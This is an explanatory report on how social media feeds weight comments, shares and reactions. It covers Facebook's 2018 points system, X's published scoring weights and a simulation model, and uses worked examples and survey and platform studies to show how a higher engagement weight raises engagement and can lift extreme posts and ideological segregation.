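# How giving more weight to comments, shares and reactions in a social media feed affects engagement, ideological segregation and extreme content

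## How a feed scores posts and how many points a comment is worth

A social media feed is the list of posts that a user sees on opening an app. On most large platforms, software orders that list by a score instead of by date, and comments, shares and reactions often add more to the score than clicks do. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) argue in *Ranking for engagement* that raising the points for comments, shares and reactions increases engagement, but also moves extreme posts up the feed and widens the gap between the news that left-wing and right-wing users read.

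### From thousands of candidates to one list

Twitter, now X, published an outline of its system in 2023, which mjtsai's *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* reproduces. Software first fetches posts from several sources, a machine-learning model then scores and ranks them, and filters remove some, such as posts from accounts the user has blocked. The current system follows roughly the same steps. According to *X For You Feed Algorithm*, xAI's description of X's public code, posts come from the accounts a user follows and from the rest of the platform, where a model picks posts for that user. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk-through of the August 2026 code, puts the number of candidates for one visit at a few thousand. Scoring narrows these to 50, of which the user is shown 35. The other 15 are spares, because a visibility check after the ranking removes some posts.

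Facebook explained its News Feed to publishers in similar terms when it overhauled the feed in 2018. According to an attendee's notes, *Facebook webinar re: January 2018 algorithm changes affecting news publishers*, the system starts with the available posts, takes in facts about each one, predicts how likely the person is to comment on, share or like it, and then gives it a score.

The score itself is simple arithmetic. For a given user and a given post, a model estimates the probability of each action the user might take. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the products:

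score = w(like) × p(like) + w(comment) × p(comment) + w(share) × p(share) + …

In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight Institute, 2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes this as the standard design of most major platforms. Machine learning estimates the probabilities from past behaviour, whereas the weights are settings that a company can change at will and often does. X's model now makes about sixty predictions per post, including some about actions that lower the post's score, such as muting the author. X then adjusts the total. It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author, and reduces an author's second post to 62.5% of its score so that one account cannot fill the screen.

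Germano and his co-authors use a simpler version, in which a post earns points for actions users have already taken. Both versions are engagement ranking, which orders posts by the activity they have drawn or will probably draw. A count of past actions is the same for everyone, whereas a predicted score is specific to each user, so the weight on comments should make little difference to the order of the feed for someone who never comments.

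### Active and passive signals

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2025) covers four years of reactions to news links. It classes views and clicks as passive engagement, and likes, shares, comments and emoji reactions as active. Time spent on a post is also a passive signal. An active signal is an act that other users can see or that the platform counts as endorsement or discussion. Copying a link to a post on X is an active signal, although other users can't see it, because X counts it as a form of sharing.

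*Ranking for engagement* uses a single number, the engagement weight η (eta), to set the balance between clicks and public reactions. A click adds one point to a post's score, and a click followed by a like or a share adds 1 + η points. At η = 0, only clicks count. A higher η makes the ranking depend more on the people who react publicly.

Passive signals also have faults, so a low η does not make a feed neutral. Narayanan credits Twitter's 2023 formula for apparently ignoring dwell time, the time a user pauses over a post. People slow down for trashy content that they would never share or endorse, and a feed that optimises for pauses shows them more of it. X has since added dwell time, with a weight of only 0.004 per predicted second. On paper, 125 predicted seconds add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

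### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

The best-known change of weights came in January 2018, when Facebook adopted a measure called Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) for its News Feed. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the reason was well-being, citing research suggesting that interacting with friends and family was better for people than passively consuming media, especially video. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

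*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, found another reason in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and personal posts written for friends had been declining for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never established the cause, but suspected that video and other professional content contributed. Encouraging more comments served both motives as long as the comments came from friends, whereas arguments between strangers would help only to reverse the decline in engagement.

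Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), went through the documents for CNN a month later. The two accounts agree on the points, except for event invitations:

| Act | Hagey and Horwitz | Metz |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 | 5 |
| Answer to an event invitation | 5 for a reply, 30 for an RSVP | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 30 |

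To count as "significant", a comment needed at least five different tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reshares and messages could also qualify by including a photo or video. A significant comment earned 30 points whether it was congratulatory or abusive. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, raised a related objection with Metz, saying that the document on the surveys behind the weights did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

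Facebook had settled on these weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also drew on experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the weights reflect, at least in part, how well each kind of feedback keeps people posting.

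Survey respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how, and Facebook could multiply the points for an interaction by a factor based on how close the two people were. The factor was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, still much more than a like from anyone.

The overhaul also added probabilities for people other than the viewer to the formula above. Under what staff called "downstream MSI", a post became more likely to appear in a user's feed if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. A user with no inclination to comment could find a post near the top because strangers several reshares away would probably comment on it. This makes the predicted score more like the simple count in *Ranking for engagement*, where active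 users shape what silent users see.

Germano and colleagues interpret the 2018 change as a rise in η. The direction is almost certainly right, since Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, said at the time that news people share and discuss would gain distribution and news they merely consume would lose some. The size of the rise is unclear. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company already took likes, comments and shares into account before 2018, but neither press account gives the earlier weights or any value for a click, the unit in which η is measured. Facebook also used the points to measure success, so the coefficients inside the ranking software may have differed from them. Because the new weights, closeness factors and downstream term were part of the same overhaul, comparing Facebook before and after January 2018 can't separate their effects.

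### X's published weights

Twitter released much of its code on 31 March 2023 and published its scoring weights separately. According to Narayanan, this was the first time a major platform had disclosed its engagement formula. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives the ratios in what appears to be the first version. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the poster answered was worth 75. Twitter soon replaced the file. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new weights, with the like still at 0.5 and the retweet at 1 but the reply at 13.5.

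The company has since rebuilt the system around a single large neural network. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the first release of the new code to 20 January 2026, after X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised new releases every four weeks. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") that the working weights followed on 13 August. In that version a like still has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. For original posts between two users who follow each other, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20, which works much like Facebook's closeness factors.

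The weight on a reply has thus fallen from 27 to 13.5 to 5, while the weight on a like has stayed at 0.5. The feed multiplies each weight by the probability that the user will act, and a different model now supplies those probabilities, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that X has cut the importance of discussion by four fifths. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's engineers also set the weights partly by how common an act is, because a rare act needs a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a user likes one post in twenty and replies to one in five hundred, the like contributes 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 points to an average post and the reply contributes 5 × 0.002 = 0.010, so the like adds more despite its smaller weight.

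X's formula uses the chance that a given viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post already has. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), which circulated after the August release, also confuses the two. Past likes and reports can still affect the score indirectly, through the data X uses to train the model.

The published numbers therefore show only part of how the feed works. In 2023 Twitter withheld the trained models and user data for privacy reasons, so outsiders could not work out why a given post reached a given person. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the January 2026 code lacked the transparency they would need to understand how X works. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, found it unclear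 what part the AI model Grok plays in setting priorities. The August weights close one of these gaps, but they do not show how large the predicted probabilities are for real users, or how those users change their behaviour in response to the feed. Narayanan's Knight Institute essay gives an example of the second problem. Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four in 2023, but the resulting gain in readers could have been smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, and only Twitter could measure it.

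### Two posts scored by hand

Suppose post A explains a town council's budget and post B attacks the party that runs the council. A model predicts that a user is more likely to click on A but more likely to comment on B. If a click is worth one point and a comment is worth η points, each post's score is p(click) + η × p(comment), where p is the predicted probability.

| | p(click) | p(comment) | Score at η = 1 | Score at η = 10 | Score at η = 30 |
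|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, budget explained | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Post B, attack on the majority | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

The posts have equal scores at η = 5, and B ranks first at higher values. The user and the posts are the same in every column. Even at η = 30, the user is very unlikely to comment on B, but a 3% chance is enough to rank it first.

X's published weights can reverse the order of two posts. For example, post A might have a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, with everything else equal. With the revised 2023 weights, B ranks higher, because A scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235 and B scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.29. With the August 2026 reply weight of 5 and the same like weight of 0.5, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.15 against 0.12 for B. The two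 posts tie at a reply weight of 8.

A post's score does not depend on its politics. A neighbour's wedding photograph that draws the same comments as the attack rises in exactly the same way. A higher η favours extreme posts only if those are the posts that people comment on and share, which depends on how users behave.

### Four outcomes that can move separately

The claim about η involves several quantities that people tend to call "polarization" in public debate without distinguishing between them. It helps to place every post on a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), with 0 as the centre.

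Extremity is the distance from the centre, whichever the direction. Ideological segregation is the distance between the average post that left-leaning users see or click and the average post that right-leaning users see or click. Three toy feeds of two posts each show how far the two can diverge:

| Left-leaning users see | Right-leaning users see | Average extremity | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
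| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 and +2 | −2 and +2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 and −1 | +1 and +1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, everyone sees only extreme content, but segregation is 0 because they all see the same content. From the second row to the third, extremity halves and segregation rises from 0 to 2.

Measured segregation also depends on whether a researcher looks at what people see or what they click. If left-leaning users in the second row open only the −2 post and right-leaning users open only the +2 post, segregation is zero in exposure and 4 in clicks. The polarization index in *Ranking for engagement* is a gap in clicks and does not directly measure what people believe. The paper's misinformation index is the average distance between clicked items and the truth. In the main results, the truth is at the centre of the scale, so this index is the same as extremity.

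Across the 1,231 news sites that Fraxanet and colleagues examined, extremity and a quality score based on expert ratings correlate at −0.48. More extreme sites tend to be less reliable, but extremity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in quality. The extremity scale places a site according to which registered voters share its links on Twitter, so a site counts as extreme when its audience leans heavily to one side, even if its articles are not hostile, false or violent.

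Amplification measures how much more of some kind of post a ranked feed shows than a stated baseline does. The baseline is usually a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. If extreme posts make up 10% of the chronological feed and 12% of the ranked one, amplification is 1.2. Suppose that a year later the followed accounts post less extreme content, and the shares fall to 4% and 8%. Amplification has risen to 2, even though users of the ranked feed now see a smaller share of extreme posts. The choice of baseline can also change the result, since a chronological feed already reflects whom people chose to follow.

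Affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and their dislike of the other. Researchers measure it by asking people how they feel, because click records don't show this. It can rise even as segregation falls. A feed that shows left-leaning users more posts by right-wing politicians narrows the gap in exposure, but if it picks insulting posts because insults draw replies, those users may well end up liking the other side less.

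## Who comments, shares and reacts, and to which posts

Giving engagement more weight moves extreme posts up the feed only if people with strong political views comment, react or share more often than moderates, and mostly on extreme posts. Much of the evidence on both points comes from Facebook, which gave researchers counts of how often users on the left, in the centre and on the right responded to news links.

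### Participation by political leaning

Fraxanet and colleagues analysed 6.27 million news links, using US data from January 2017 to December 2020. Facebook had sorted users into five groups, from −2 (most liberal) to +2 (most conservative), according to the political pages they liked. The data include the number of views, clicks, shares, comments and reactions each link received from each group.

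A group that is larger, or that sees more news, will leave more comments even if its members are no more likely to comment on what they see. The researchers therefore divided each group's comments by the number of times its members viewed posts, and did the same for the other signals. To compare rare signals with common ones, they then divided each group's rate by that of the most active group, which gives the most active group a score of 1. For example, if the far left writes six comments per thousand views, the centre three and the far right five, their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.83. This pattern, high at both ends and low in the middle, is called U-shaped participation.

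Clicks formed only a slight U. Most active signals formed a clearer one, but they differed a good deal, and the points Facebook adopted in 2018 did not follow the same order:

| Signal | Shape across the five groups | Facebook's points, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| "Angry" reaction | Most pronounced U | 5 |
| Comment | Strong U | 30 if "significant" |
| Like | Clear U | 1 |
| "Haha" reaction | Clear but weaker U | 5 |
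| "Love" reaction | Flatter | 5 |
| Share | Flattest | 5, or 30 if "significant" |

A platform that raises the weight on comments therefore gives users at both ends of the political spectrum more influence over the ranking. Raising the weight on shares changes users' relative influence much less.

The feed may have produced part of the U-shaped pattern. Facebook was already ranking posts by how likely each user was to respond, so strong partisans may have seen more of the posts they tend to comment on. That would raise their comments per view even if they were no more inclined to comment than other users.

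### Counting acts and counting people

Users who liked none of the political pages have no score and do not appear in the U-shaped pattern. Fraxanet and colleagues report that these users had three times as many views as the scored groups but a similar amount of active engagement. The news they clicked on closely resembled that of centrist users. This fits the idea of a large, mostly moderate audience that reads and stays silent. However, the grouping exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because people who rarely engage actively are less likely to like a page and so get a score.

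*Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) measures the imbalance using the same Facebook data for political news from 2019. Roughly a quarter of users had a score, and they accounted for 72% to 87% of engagement with news articles, depending on the measure. The average scored user therefore engaged with news articles about 8 to 20 times as much as the average unscored user.

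Activity may be just as uneven within each political group, but the Facebook data can't show this because they contain only totals, not records of individual users. Suppose a thousand far-right users and a thousand moderates each see the same number of posts. Ten of the far-right users write 50 comments each, 300 of the moderates write one each, and nobody else comments. The far right then has the higher comment rate, with 500 comments to the moderates' 300, even though thirty times as many moderates commented. Fraxanet and colleagues accept that a small, very active minority may explain some of their results.

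A ranking that only counts past comments treats 500 comments the same whether they come from ten people or from 500. The number of commenters does matter if the ranking uses predictions of how likely each user is to comment. A higher comment weight then mainly reorders the feeds of the ten heavy commenters, unless the formula includes something like Facebook's "downstream" term.

*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) uses the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey in which respondents report how warmly they feel towards each party and how often they post about politics. On both Facebook and Twitter/X, people who felt warmer towards their own party and colder towards the other posted about politics more often. On Twitter/X that link grew stronger between 2020 and 2024 as overall participation fell. Because the survey counts people rather than activity,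 it is unlikely that a handful of hyperactive accounts produced the whole pattern. However, the survey measures affective polarization and posting, whereas the Facebook data measure page likes and responses to links.

In the ranking experiment of *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), participants quite often called themselves moderate in general but held a strong view on a particular issue. Such users may comment, share or react when that issue comes up.

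### Which articles people share

Most links that people share on Facebook have little to do with politics. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, examined 7 million links that US users shared in the second half of 2014. All three worked for Facebook at the time. Their software classed about 13% of the links as "hard" content, such as politics, national news and world affairs, and the rest as "soft" content, such as sport, entertainment and travel. The most frequently shared hard links were clearly partisan, meaning that mostly liberals or mostly conservatives had shared them. This measure does not show how extreme a link's text was. A higher weight on shares would thus have affected a great deal of sport and entertainment as well as partisan news.

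Fraxanet and colleagues found that liberals' clicks clustered around left-leaning sites and centrists' around neutral ones. Conservatives' clicks formed two clusters, one near the centre and one on the far right. The researchers found no relevant differences when they repeated the analysis with comments, likes and shares. Active users on the right therefore direct much of their activity at extreme sites. The evidence that active users on the left do the same is weaker, because liberals favoured their own side but engaged less with its most extreme outlets.

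A single score for a whole site can miss large differences between its articles, however. Braghieri and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on expert ratings and used it to score about a million political articles from some 100 US outlets on a scale from −3 (very left-wing) to +3 (very right-wing). About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet, and 30% was between outlets. At both the New York Times and Fox News, at least half of the articles were neutral or leaned against the outlet's usual side. A left-wing user who comments only on the most partisan columns in the New York Times would look fairly moderate in a study that scores whole sites.

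When articles are scored individually, more extreme ones are clearly more likely to be shared widely. A centrist article had an 11% chance of reaching 100 public shares on Facebook, compared with more than 40% for articles at least two points from the centre.

This is compatible with the finding that political groups share at similar rates. Suppose 10 of 100 articles are extreme and receive 20% of all shares. The extreme articles then average 2.25 times as many shares as the others, even if every political group shares at the same rate. In the 2019 data, only 11% of articles lay two points or more from the centre, and partisans shared selectively. Liberals with an affinity score shared left-leaning articles about three times as often as moderate ones and almost never shared right-leaning ones, and conservatives did the reverse. Giving shares more weight can therefore still promote extreme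 articles, although it favours extreme users less than giving comments more weight does.

The fourfold difference partly reflects what users like to share, but it also depends on which articles outlets post on their own pages and on Facebook's ranking, which determines how many people see them. Some of the advantage of extreme articles may also come from the appeal of opinion writing in general. Forty-three percent of opinion pieces lay at least two points from the centre, compared with 2% of other articles, and opinion pieces were 31% more common among widely shared articles than among all those published.

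Sharers often had not read the article, at least not through Facebook. The partisan pattern was the same whether or not people had clicked on the link before sharing it, which suggests that they can tell which side an article is on from its headline. Shares and clicks may therefore favour different material. Guess, Aslett and colleagues (2021), in *Cracking Open the News Feed*, found such a difference in source credibility. Facebook users viewed articles from credible sources about 7.5 times as often as those from low-credibility sources but shared them only about 5.5 times as often. The low-credibility articles therefore drew roughly 36% more shares per view.

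### Posts about the other side

People can also respond to a post because of whom it is about. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by US news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from the years before the 2020 election. They counted the words in each post that referred to either political side, such as politicians' names or labels like "leftist", and estimated how engagement changed with each additional word. They controlled for how many followers the account had and whether the post contained a link, photo or video.

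Each word about the opposing side was associated with about 67% more shares or retweets overall, 41% more for news outlets and 99% more for members of Congress. Words about the account's own side had no reliable effect overall, and each negative emotional word was associated with only about 14% more. In posts by liberal outlets, each word about conservatives was associated with 3.3 times as many "angry" reactions; in posts by conservative outlets, each word about liberals was associated with 1.8 times as many. Words about the opposing side also strongly predicted comments. Angry reactions and comments show the most pronounced U in the data of Fraxanet and colleagues, so giving them more weight may favour both extreme users and posts about opponents.

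The word "animosity" in the paper's title is stronger than a word count can support. One of the most popular posts from a liberal outlet, with 82,886 shares, only announced that President Trump had been impeached, yet it counts as language about the other side. The regressions also don't account for how many people saw each post. If the feed already favoured posts about opponents, those posts would get more shares even if each viewer was no more likely to share them. Rathje and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and that they could not see who was responding.

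*Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) examined 62,118 posts by 484 partisan US accounts from around the time Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024. As in earlier work, hostility towards the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement. But after the assassination attempt, Republicans engaged much more with messages of solidarity with their own side, and Democrats did the same after Biden withdrew.

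Evidence from other countries is mixed. In *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025), tweets attacking another party drew more likes and retweets than tweets praising the politician's own, and the difference was larger for likes. But in Ukraine, according to *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* (2024), pro-Ukrainian posts expressing solidarity drew 92% more engagement on Facebook and 68% more on Twitter after the Russian invasion of 2022. Hostility towards the other side added 1% on Facebook and had no measurable effect on Twitter. Solidarity had increased engagement more than hostility even before the invasion. How much engagement posts about opponents draw thus seems to depend on the conflict and the moment, so giving engagement more weight would not reward hostility equally everywhere.

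Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) point out in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* that most research on such language is correlational, so it is unclear why people respond to it.

### What a comment means

A like usually expresses approval, but a comment may praise a post, correct it or insult its author. Even an "angry" reaction is ambiguous, since the user may be angry at the post or at the politician it attacks.

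Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, show how far comments and approval can diverge. With Color of Change, a US racial justice organisation, they advertised posts on subjects such as voting rights and policing to about 135,000 Facebook users in early 2025, then compared areas by their vote in 2020:

| Share of people reached who | Strongly Democratic areas | Strongly Republican areas |
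|---|---|---|
| Reacted | about 10% | 7.5% |
| Commented | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Left a supportive comment | about 0.3% | about 0.3% |

In Republican areas, fewer people reacted but more commented. Less than a quarter of those comments were supportive, and nearly 80% had a negative tone, compared with 56% in Democratic areas. Few comments anywhere offered facts or explanation.

Suppose a reaction is worth one point and a comment 30. At these rates, the posts earn 100 + 8 × 30 = 340 points per thousand people reached in the Democratic areas and 75 + 13 × 30 = 465 in the Republican ones. With any comment weight above five, the posts score higher where fewer people approve of them.

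This doesn't show that conservatives generally comment more than liberals. All the posts were progressive, and conservative posts might provoke the same response in Democratic areas. The areas also differ in other ways, such as the age of their residents, and Facebook chose which users saw the advertisements based on how likely they were to engage.

In a second campaign, Donati and Song tested how such comments affect later readers. They showed the posts to about a million new users, randomly assigned to see no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. They hid all new comments so that participants could not influence one another. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and link clicks by 15%, compared with no comments. Supportive comments had little effect. The increases were small in absolute terms, at 0.034 percentage points for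 clicks, and appeared mainly in conservative areas.

Under engagement ranking, an opposing comment can therefore raise a post twice, because the comment earns the post points and so do the responses it provokes. But in a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2%, so more engagement did not mean more support.

Hostile comments also mean that extreme users don't always boost extreme posts. When a far-right user attacks a moderate left-wing post, the comment raises the moderate post's score. If the software treats the attack as a sign of interest, it will show that user more posts from the left, which reduces ideological segregation in exposure. Comments increase that segregation only to the extent that people comment on their own side's posts. For news links on Facebook they mostly did, according to Fraxanet and colleagues, but the posts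 about racial justice show that on a divisive subject most comments can come from the opposing side.

Users express disagreement differently on other platforms. Reddit users can downvote a post, and *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) measures engagement there as upvotes minus downvotes. For Bluesky it counts likes, replies, quotes and reposts, so a hostile reply still adds to the total. Earlier research cited by Fraxanet and colleagues found that people of different political leanings mixed more on Reddit than on Facebook, even at the extremes. Participation could still be U-shaped despite such mixing if users at both ends argue with each other while moderates only read. It is unclear whether participation is flatter on Reddit or Bluesky.

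## How more weight on active signals raises engagement and lifts extreme posts

When a feed uses comments, reactions and shares to rank posts, the people who leave them influence what everyone else sees. A post near the top of the feed gets more clicks, some of the people who click then like or share it, and those likes and shares help keep it near the top. Germano and colleagues built a mathematical model of this feedback loop. In the model, they can change the engagement weight η while holding everything else constant, which is hard to do on a real platform.

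### The model step by step

The platform in the model shows all users the same ranked list of news items about a single question, such as whether a vaccine does more good than harm. Each item has a position y on a line from left to right, and each user has a position x on the same line. Both items and users follow a bell curve around the centre, so moderates outnumber extremists. Users arrive one at a time, and each goes through the same steps:

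1. The user looks at the list and can tell which side of the centre each item is on, but not how far out it is. Most users prefer items from their own side. The others prefer the opposite side or have no preference.
2. The user clicks on exactly one item and is more likely to choose one near the top.
3. After reading the item, the user may like or share it. This happens only if the item is close to the user's own position and the user is an "active" type. The further a user is from the centre, the higher the chance of being active.
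4. The item gains 1 point if the user only clicked, or 1 + η points if the user also liked or shared it.
5. The platform sorts the list again by total points, and the next user sees the new order.

"Close" means within half a standard deviation of the user's own position. The standard deviation measures how spread out opinions are, and on a bell curve about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the centre. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a user is active is

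1 − exp(−z² / 2)

where exp is the exponential function and z is the user's distance from the centre in standard deviations. The chance is zero at the centre, 12% at half a standard deviation, 39% at one and 86% at two. A further setting, α, can make the rise steeper. Germano and colleagues did not derive this curve from users' motives. They chose it to reflect the evidence for U-shaped participation, and they say its exact form matters less than the fact that it rises with extremity.

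After many users have passed through, the clicks settle into a pattern that the paper summarises in one line:

clicks at position y ∝ (1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∝ | "is proportional to" |
| y | An item's position on the left–right line |
| f(y) | How common items at that position are |
| μ(y) (mu) | The likes and shares an item at y would get per click if its place in the list made no difference |
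| η (eta) | The engagement weight |

At η = 0, the bracket equals 1 everywhere, so clicks are proportional to the supply of items. People can still like and share, but this doesn't affect what anyone else sees. As η rises, the term with μ(y) makes up more of the bracket. Suppose μ is 0.02 for an item at the centre and 0.10 for one further out. At η = 10, the brackets are 1.2 and 2. At η = 100, they are 3 and 11, so the outer item gets almost four times as many clicks, relative to supply, as the central one.

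μ(y) depends on how many users hold views near y, how readily they click on the item and how likely they are to be active. Few of the many users near the centre are active, and there are very few users at the far ends, though nearly all of them are active. With the simplest activity curve, μ peaks about 1.2 standard deviations from the centre, and more than a fifth of users hold views further out than that. The items that gain most from a higher η are therefore those of committed partisans rather than those of the outermost fringe.

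However, the formula exaggerates the effect of a very high η, because even the last item in the list gets some clicks and no number of likes can lift an item above first place. Germano and colleagues derive the formula from a result that allows for this. In that result, clicks rise linearly with popularity from a minimum level, but the formula leaves out that minimum.

### A moderate and an extreme article

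In an illustrative example, a moderate article has drawn 120 clicks and an extreme one 100. Of the people who clicked, 30% liked or shared the moderate article and 50% the extreme one. If η is the weight on likes and shares, the moderate article scores 120 + 36η and the extreme one 100 + 50η. The scores are equal at η ≈ 1.43.

| | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate article | 120 | 156 | 480 |
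| Extreme article | 100 | 150 | 600 |

The rates are close to real ones. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* measured the behaviour of 432 people. Of those with extreme views, 47% to 50% said they would like or share an article they had clicked on, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else. The measured rates are for types of users, though, not types of articles.

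The same participants were about 1.09 times as likely to click on an item as on the one just below it. Suppose that another 220 people arrive and each clicks on one of the two articles. The articles appeal to them as before, except that whichever is first now has this 9% advantage:

| Second round | η = 1, moderate article first | η = 10, extreme article first |
|---|---|---|
| New clicks on the moderate article | 125 | 115 |
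| New clicks on the extreme article | 95 | 105 |
| New likes and shares, both articles | 85 | 87 |
| Leader's advantage in points after round one | 6 | 120 |
| Leader's advantage after round two | 25 | 287 |

Without the advantage of first place, the two leads would only have doubled, to 12 and 240. The rest of the increase comes from the feedback loop. Moving up one place has a small effect, but the effect compounds over a longer list. If the two articles were first and last in a list of ten, the extreme one would get 142 of the 220 clicks when it was first and 61 when it was last.

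The loop also makes a ranking harder to reverse. After the second round at η = 10, the platform would have to cut η to below about 0.96 to move the moderate article back to the top, although the dividing line was 1.43 a round earlier. After the second round at η = 1, it would have to raise η above 2.03 to move the extreme article to the top.

Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, proved that the order of such rankings eventually stops changing if, roughly speaking, a higher place helps an item. Sometimes more than one final order is possible, and which one emerges depends on chance events early on. For the two articles in the example, the moderate one always ends up first if η is below about 0.6, and the extreme one always does if η is above about 2.9. Between those values, whichever article is ahead gains points faster, so an early lead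 can become permanent.

A higher η thus makes extreme items more likely to win, but doesn't guarantee that they win in every case. To account for luck, Germano and colleagues report averages over a very large number of runs.

### From η = 0 to η = 100

Germano and colleagues simulated a ranking that ignores likes and shares and one that counts each like or share as much as a hundred clicks. Clicks form a single hump around the centre under the first ranking, but split into two humps, one on each side, under the second. The polarization index, a gap in clicks, rises from 1.8 to 2.8. The misinformation index, which here equals the average extremity of the clicked items, rises from 2.4 to 3.6. Both indices are distances on the model's own line, so their sizes mean little outside the model.

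The two indices rise in nearly the same proportion, one by a little over half and the other by exactly half. This suggests that users do not click on their own side more often at the higher weight. Everyone still sees the same list, but the left-wing and right-wing items on it are further from the centre. A right-leaning user who clicks on a left-wing item will therefore tend to find a more extreme one than before. Germano and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Chris Bail's argument that social media work like a "prism", which distorts people's picture of each other and drowns out moderates. The simulation does not measure what users think of the other side, so it shows only how such a picture could arise.

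Engagement, which the paper defines as clicks plus likes and shares, also rises with η. Each user clicks on exactly one item, so the number of clicks can't change and the whole gain comes from likes and shares. A higher η moves clicks from items that get few likes per click to items that get many, so the same number of clicks produces more likes. In the example above, the result is 87 new likes and shares instead of 85. In the proof, the gain depends on the variance of 1 + μ(y), which measures how much items differ in the likes they attract and is positive whenever they differ.

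This argument would hold even without extreme posts. A list of gardening tips would also draw more likes and shares at a higher η, because the most likeable tips would move up. If a platform raised η and saw activity increase, it could not tell from that increase alone whether extreme posts had benefited.

The model probably makes the gain in engagement look safer than it is. Germano and colleagues note that promoting niche content could have put off the moderate majority but doesn't in their model. However, users in the model can't close the app, scroll past everything or visit less often the following week, so a moderate who dislikes the whole list still clicks on something. On a real platform, promoting niche content could bring more likes from active users but fewer visits from others, and the net effect would have to be measured.

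### When moderates share as readily as extremists

The rise in polarization, unlike the rise in engagement, depends on who likes and shares. Germano and colleagues repeated the simulation with one change, giving every user the same chance of being active. Users still liked or shared only items close to their own view. Raising η from 0 to 100 again increased engagement, but this time clicks moved towards the centre:

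| | η = 0 | η = 100, extreme users more active | η = 100, all users equally active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization index | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Misinformation index | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

Most users are near the centre, so if they like and share as readily as anyone else, central items collect the most likes and a higher η lifts those items rather than extreme ones. The ranking then pools what many people know. Germano and colleagues suggest that this could happen with film recommendations or reviews of a service. They also give the example of the early COVID-19 pandemic, when people shared practical information about symptoms and local infection rates before the subject became partisan. This also fits the Facebook data of Bakshy and colleagues, in which shares of political news clustered at the two partisan ends but shares of sport and entertainment did not.

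Real participation is somewhere between these two cases, and U-shaped participation alone does not guarantee that a higher η lifts extreme items. Extreme users must also be active enough to make up for their smaller numbers. Suppose 100 people with views near the centre read a central item, and 50 people with extreme views read an item that suits them. If 30% of the first group and 50% of the second like what they read, the central item gets 30 likes and the extreme one 25. Participation is U-shaped, but a higher η still favours the central item. The extreme item gets more likes only if more than 60% of its readers like it.

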